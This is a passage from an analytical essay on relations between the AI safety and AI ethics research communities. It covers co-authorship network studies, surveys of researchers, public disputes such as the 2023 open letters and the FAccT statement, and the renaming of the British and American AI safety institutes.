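The finding that over 80% of collaborations stay within safety or ethics covers only links between authors with a single label, and 51.0% of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed. It therefore does not show that over 80% of *all* collaborations stay within a community. In an invented example with 100 links between single-label authors and 150 links that involve a mixed author, if 83 of the first 100 stayed within a community, they would be only a third of all 250 links. The finding for single-label authors is still considerable, because about half of their links would stay within a community if they chose partners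 at random.

Whether an author counts as mixed also depends on the keywords. "Machine ethics" is an ethics keyword, while "explainability" and "human feedback" are safety keywords, although fairness researchers often write about explanations too. A single match from the other list makes an author mixed, and each further paper is another chance of a match. Only 18.3% of all authors are mixed, compared with 51.0% of those with two or more papers. A robustness researcher who once wrote about machine ethics would usually count as mixed and be excluded from the 83.1%. The measure is therefore likely to omit people who might have connected the fields.

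Roytburg and Miller tested how their method chose which papers to include, and two people agreed closely with each other and with the language model on those choices. The test did not cover the safety and ethics labels, which depend on keywords that had produced many false matches in an earlier trial (41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics).

Any such labels also depend on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would make most fairness research part of AI safety, and much of the gap would disappear by definition. They argue that the definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

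### Whether a few people hold the fields together

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller state that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results are about authors rather than papers. They looked for the shortest chains of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected people. They repeated the count after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random, and again after rewiring the co-author links without changing how many each author had.

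| Authors with the most links | Chains through them | With shuffled labels | With rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the chains, but they lie on 86.4% even when the labels are meaningless. Nearly all of the concentration is therefore a general feature of this network, in which a few senior researchers have many co-authors, and is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

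The distance between the fields is better evidence of separation. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled. Such chains connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly easier to reach from a safety author than from another ethics author. The ethics field seems to be loosely connected internally, which partly explains the low figure for contact between the fields.

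### Asking and observing researchers

Publication data cannot show why people choose their co-authors. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. Thirty-two of the 93 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (on AI in its social setting), 25 governance work and 10 normative work. The team recruited most of the 93 through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

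The participants rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers rated methods with human participants 0.74 points above other methods, while technical researchers rated them only 0.42 points above. Everyone's preference was 0.33 points weaker for future risks such as extinction, which left technical researchers with almost none (0.09). Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than the sociotechnical and governance groups did.

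The disciplines largely agreed on how serious the four risks were, which is surprising if they are divided mainly over present and future harms. In this sample, they disagreed more clearly about evidence. One technical interviewee thought qualitative findings might be "easier to manipulate" than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale could not see what ten careful interviews could teach them.

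Averaged over all participants, lack of time was the greatest barrier, followed by lack of money. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, and another had priced a single study of people using AI at $300,000. Some junior researchers said their supervisors opposed such studies. One technical researcher avoided these studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss the results as "'woman' research".

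Moral-judgment datasets mostly use people as a source of labels, though they look like research on people. Bo and colleagues told participants that working with an existing dataset of human answers did not count as human research. By that standard, training a model on ETHICS would not count, but the COMPAS survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues clearly would, because it examined why people found something unfair. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include participants superficially to make a study look valid.

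The sample probably understates the divide. People who attend a conference meant to unite two fields are unlikely to be the most hostile to either, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area. Bo and colleagues also suspect that sceptics of human research were less willing to be interviewed. Few participants were industry researchers, and over 90% lived in North America or Europe.

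In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the safety community forms and sustains itself by examining its web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities have merged several groups, interested in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with one's time and money), the long-term future and existential risk, into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge.

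Their account suggests how two groups could become separate without either rejecting the other. A student joins a reading group, follows its forums, takes its career advice and joins an AI company, where the student still finds papers through the same forums. The student might never come across FAccT. Parts of this description fit the ML safety programme. A fund concerned with humanity's future paid for ETHICS, and the Center for AI Safety built a forecasting system.

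Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the ethics community out of their detailed analysis, so their work cannot show whether that community is any less closed. Their article appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's introduction, which argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Given this setting, the article probably has a critical outlook, but that does not make its description wrong. A talk announcement by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, mentions a second project by the same team on the working practices of alignment researchers, which would come closer to value learning.

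### What it would take to show cause

None of this research looks separately at the accident-focused researchers who took up machine ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined papers from the Center for AI Safety and the ML Safety workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with papers from Google Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and many others. Roytburg and Miller sorted people by keywords, and Bo and colleagues by discipline. Ahmed and colleagues described a community defined by its interest in existential risk, which *Concrete Problems* had tried to set aside.

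The timing of the data is also unsuitable for showing cause. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of data into one network, starting in 2020, the year ETHICS appeared, so there is no earlier period to compare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include papers from 2018 onwards, and the language of the two fields has become more similar since then, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the ethics average. They caution that AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more alike. Both fields have also started studying chatbots, which would bring their vocabulary closer with or without machine ethics.

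A better study would begin with papers that build on the 2016 and 2021 agendas. It would follow the authors who went on to publish moral-judgment datasets, and compare them with similar authors from the same institutions who kept to subjects such as robustness. The outcome might be the share of each author's papers with a co-author from the ethics community. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

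| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who took up moral judgment | 4% | 12% | +8 points |
| Similar authors who did not | 3% | 8% | +5 points |

Contact grew in both groups, so only the extra 3 points could be due to the new subject. Even those might have another cause, since a researcher who already had friends in AI ethics would be more likely to choose the subject. Interviews about how each collaboration began could help separate the two explanations. The study would also have to record hostile engagement, because a paper that provokes a detailed attack increases contact too.

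Only about 2% of safety papers bridge the two communities, too few for such a study to rely on counting them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, researchers would need roughly 1,100 papers in each group, and far fewer moral-judgment datasets exist. They could instead measure a more common outcome, such as citations of the other field, or read every response to a few well-known datasets and classify each as adopting, correcting or rejecting the work.

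## Public cooperation and dispute between the two communities

Since 2022, AI safety and AI ethics researchers have argued publicly mostly about money, extinction risk and influence over policy, and hardly at all about moral-judgment datasets. In the same years, people from both communities signed joint statements, and the British and American governments made their own decisions about whether fairness belongs with safety.

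### The NeurIPS workshop and the *Wired* essay, 2022

The 2022 NeurIPS conference hosted a workshop on ML safety. In their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers wrote that they knew of no earlier workshop at a top machine learning conference that explicitly discussed existential risk. They offered $50,000 in prizes for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. These explanations had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them.

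The prize topics were the four areas of the 2021 agenda. *ML Safety Newsletter #5* includes alignment with human values among them, so a paper on machine ethics would have qualified, and a fairness paper might have too if it presented fairness as one of those values. But a fairness researcher who studied present harms and saw no connection to catastrophe could not have won the second $50,000. The prizes had the same emphasis that had made fairness marginal to the 2021 agenda.

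Timnit Gebru criticised the workshop in *Wired* on 30 November 2022, as part of a broader attack on effective altruism. The cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main donors, had collapsed that month. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, wrote that the movement's ideology was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". She contrasted "a hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few" with the work of Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive the Māori language and licensed its data so that Māori people benefit first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most tasks.)

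Gebru's objection was about who funds research and who chooses its aims, so a better moral-judgment dataset would not have answered it. The objection applies indirectly to the ETHICS dataset, because a fund with ties to effective altruism paid for it. Some effective altruists replied that Gebru had confused safety researchers' aims with the business interests of investors who funded some of them. A funder's interests do not make a finding false, but a $50,000 prize for discussing one kind of risk can easily affect what people choose to write about, which was a large part of her complaint.

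### The open letters of 2023

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the letter.

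The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they said they were not surprised that the letter came from "a longtermist organization" (one that gives great weight to the distant future), but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had supported it.

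*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It calls for regulation covering transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. The 2016 definition of an accident is based on the designer's intent, whereas the statement focuses on the company's actions. These approaches can lead to different remedies for the same harm, as in the Uber case.

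Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters noted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. In *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), the research organisation Data & Society backed the four authors and called for government regulation based on people's rights instead of more self-regulation by companies.

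Critics said fairness was being neglected, and wanted racist and sexist bias to be among the harms addressed first. The two sides did not argue about how to measure fairness or whether a model could learn morality. Their policy positions were closer than their language suggests, since both wanted to restrain AI companies and they agreed about watermarks.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety declared in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among more than 350 signers. The organisation explained in its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

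The statement probably made it harder for fairness researchers to see the Center as interested in ethics, because it associated the Center with extinction risk and with the heads of companies that the *Stochastic Parrots* authors wanted regulated. Someone who knew the Center only from the statement would not have expected its director to publish a textbook with a section on fairness a year later. But Gebru had made her main complaints six months before the statement, so it can only have confirmed her opinion.

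### A statement and conferences with people from both sides

FAccT published a statement in June 2023, during its annual conference in Chicago. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* placed it in the context of the extinction statement and the pause letter, although FAccT mentioned neither. The signers welcomed calls for AI that protects public interests and fundamental rights. Their examples of harm included biased algorithms denying people healthcare, and they wrote that "we already have tools to help build a safer technological future".

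Fairness was central to the statement, which more than 250 people eventually signed. FAccT's list of signatories includes Gebru, Deborah Raji, Roel Dobbe, Andrew Selbst and danah boyd, as well as Alexandra Chouldechova, who signed as a member of the executive committee. It also includes the safety researchers Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who are known for work on existential risk and value learning.

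This is good evidence that the two communities could cooperate at a tense time, but weaker evidence that they had settled any of their disputes. The text does not rank present harms against future ones, so a researcher who feared extinction could sign it without giving up that view.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) appeared at the same conference, the main one for fairness research. Safety researchers had for years studied agentic systems, which pursue goals with limited supervision. Joint research of this kind requires more agreement than a signature does, because the authors must agree on definitions and on what counts as evidence.

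The name of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI refers to both communities. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the 2015 agenda, became its president, and the association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Unlike a joint statement, such a conference gives researchers a regular place to meet, though it mostly attracts people who already want contact with the other community.

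### How governments drew the line

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

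Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle added in a statement to the UK Parliament that the institute's work did not focus on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". If they were right, the government was dropping Sunak's promise more than ending an active programme on bias.

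Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development".

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the parliamentary science committee, that other parts of the department dealt with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". He also addressed a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The government was therefore prepared to treat accidents with advanced models, but not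 patterns of discrimination, as security matters.

Kyle's division of work between the institute and the fairness programme is close to the one in the 2016 and 2021 agendas, which supported fairness research but left it to other people. It also has the same weakness, because he gave the institute a leading role in testing AI models but described no comparable role for the fairness programme.

Some critics from the ethics side had other concerns. Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In the institute's response, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf warned about the use of advanced models in defence and called for independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". The government had announced the new name and an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on the same day. The statement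 did not mention bias, and many safety researchers would share Khlaaf's demand for independent safety checks.

In the United States, officials removed fairness and safety together from an agreement with researchers. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, discusses a *Wired* report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, had changed its instructions to the institute's scientific partners. NIST had previously encouraged them to identify discrimination in models' outputs. In the new agreement, it told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

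Smith, who works on responsible AI at Berkeley, replied that bias is a measurable fault in a product. In a study of ten varieties of English, Smith and colleagues found that ChatGPT responded worse to varieties other than standard American and British English. Comprehension was 9% lower, and demeaning content was 25% worse. The accented-speech experiment in *Concrete Problems* concerned a similar fault.

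The Trump administration used "bias" to describe the ideas a chatbot expresses, whereas fairness researchers usually measure how a system treats people. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* describes a July 2025 executive order that barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias and counted diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of it. Donald Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Both meanings of "bias" later came up in reactions to the exchange rates between lives.

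The word "safety" also disappeared from the names of the American bodies. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. In May 2026, NIST renamed the associated consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups, which has "Bias Effects" in its title, aims to help intelligence analysts use language models. The group's listed subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not unequal treatment of groups.

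These decisions changed the position of the two communities differently in each country, though none of them was about machine ethics. In Britain, safety researchers kept an institute that fairness researchers had lost a claim on. In the United States, both groups lost official recognition in the same document, which gave them a shared reason to object.

### Alliances and disputes in 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) called for people to stay in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also endorsed it, and Merve Hickok of the center had signed the FAccT statement in 2023.

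Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations that want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". "Fair" seems to refer mainly to ownership and economic benefit, since the coalition complains that a few corporations decide who owns people's data and who profits from AI. This idea of fairness is closer to Gebru's reasons for admiring Te Hiku Media than to the error rates in the COMPAS dispute.

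In October 2026, Gebru still considered claims about extinction from AI overblown. Interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype of AI, she argued that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In her view, company leaders present their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" to avoid discussing unreliable products and their own liability under existing law.

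On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development. The statement focuses on extinction risk, money and power, and does not mention discrimination or moral judgment.

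The first 92 signers were a mixed group that included Hendrycks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. It also included Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, and Émile Torres, who had worked with Gebru on a critique of the "TESCREAL" ideologies, which include effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru said in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that her main interest in that critique was the link between eugenics and the pursuit of AGI.

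Hendrycks told reporters, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." Of the 92 first signers, Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Thomas Dietterich and Roman Yampolskiy had also signed the FAccT statement three years earlier. All four are better known for work on safety or general machine learning than on fairness. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Raji were not among the first signers, but the list had grown to more than 1,000 names by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

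Gebru and the Center have both come to think that AI companies use talk of danger to gain influence, but they still disagree about the danger itself. The Center objects that Anthropic is racing towards something that could escape control, while Gebru thinks such descriptions are part of the marketing. They could support the same disclosure law, but would probably disagree about what companies should have to disclose.

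Researchers who disagreed about the science still cooperated politically. Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell had challenged the Center's finding that GPT-4o values lives unequally, but both signed the Center's statement.

### What the order of events can show about causes

The extinction statement cannot have started the dispute, because Gebru's essay came first. ETHICS and the audit of Delphi came before both, so machine ethics could have contributed, but so could many other factors. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day Gebru's essay appeared, and public interest in AI then grew so quickly that both communities had much more influence to compete for.

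One way to judge how much machine ethics contributed to these disputes is to ask whether each would still make sense without it. If nobody had built a moral-judgment dataset, Gebru could still have objected to the prize money, and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors to the pause letter. The British and American decisions would be just as easy to explain. The Delphi dispute is the clear exception, since it was entirely about machine ethics, but the Delphi team did not belong to the ML safety group. People may also have had reasons they did not state. For example, a fairness researcher who already disliked ETHICS might have been quicker to distrust the extinction statement.

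Journalists also favour conflict, and are more likely to cover an angry reply to an open letter than a paper two researchers wrote together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found more bridging papers than confrontational ones, so the public disputes may make the research seem more hostile than it is.

Joint signatures are just as hard to interpret. Critch and Borhane Blili-Hamelin both signed the FAccT statement, though Critch had co-written the ETHICS paper and Blili-Hamelin published a critique of it the following year. Critch's work on moral judgment may have given him an interest in fairness. He had also co-written *ARCHES*, which dealt with conflicts between the people an AI system serves, and that could equally explain his signature. The list gives only his name and employers, not his reasons for signing.
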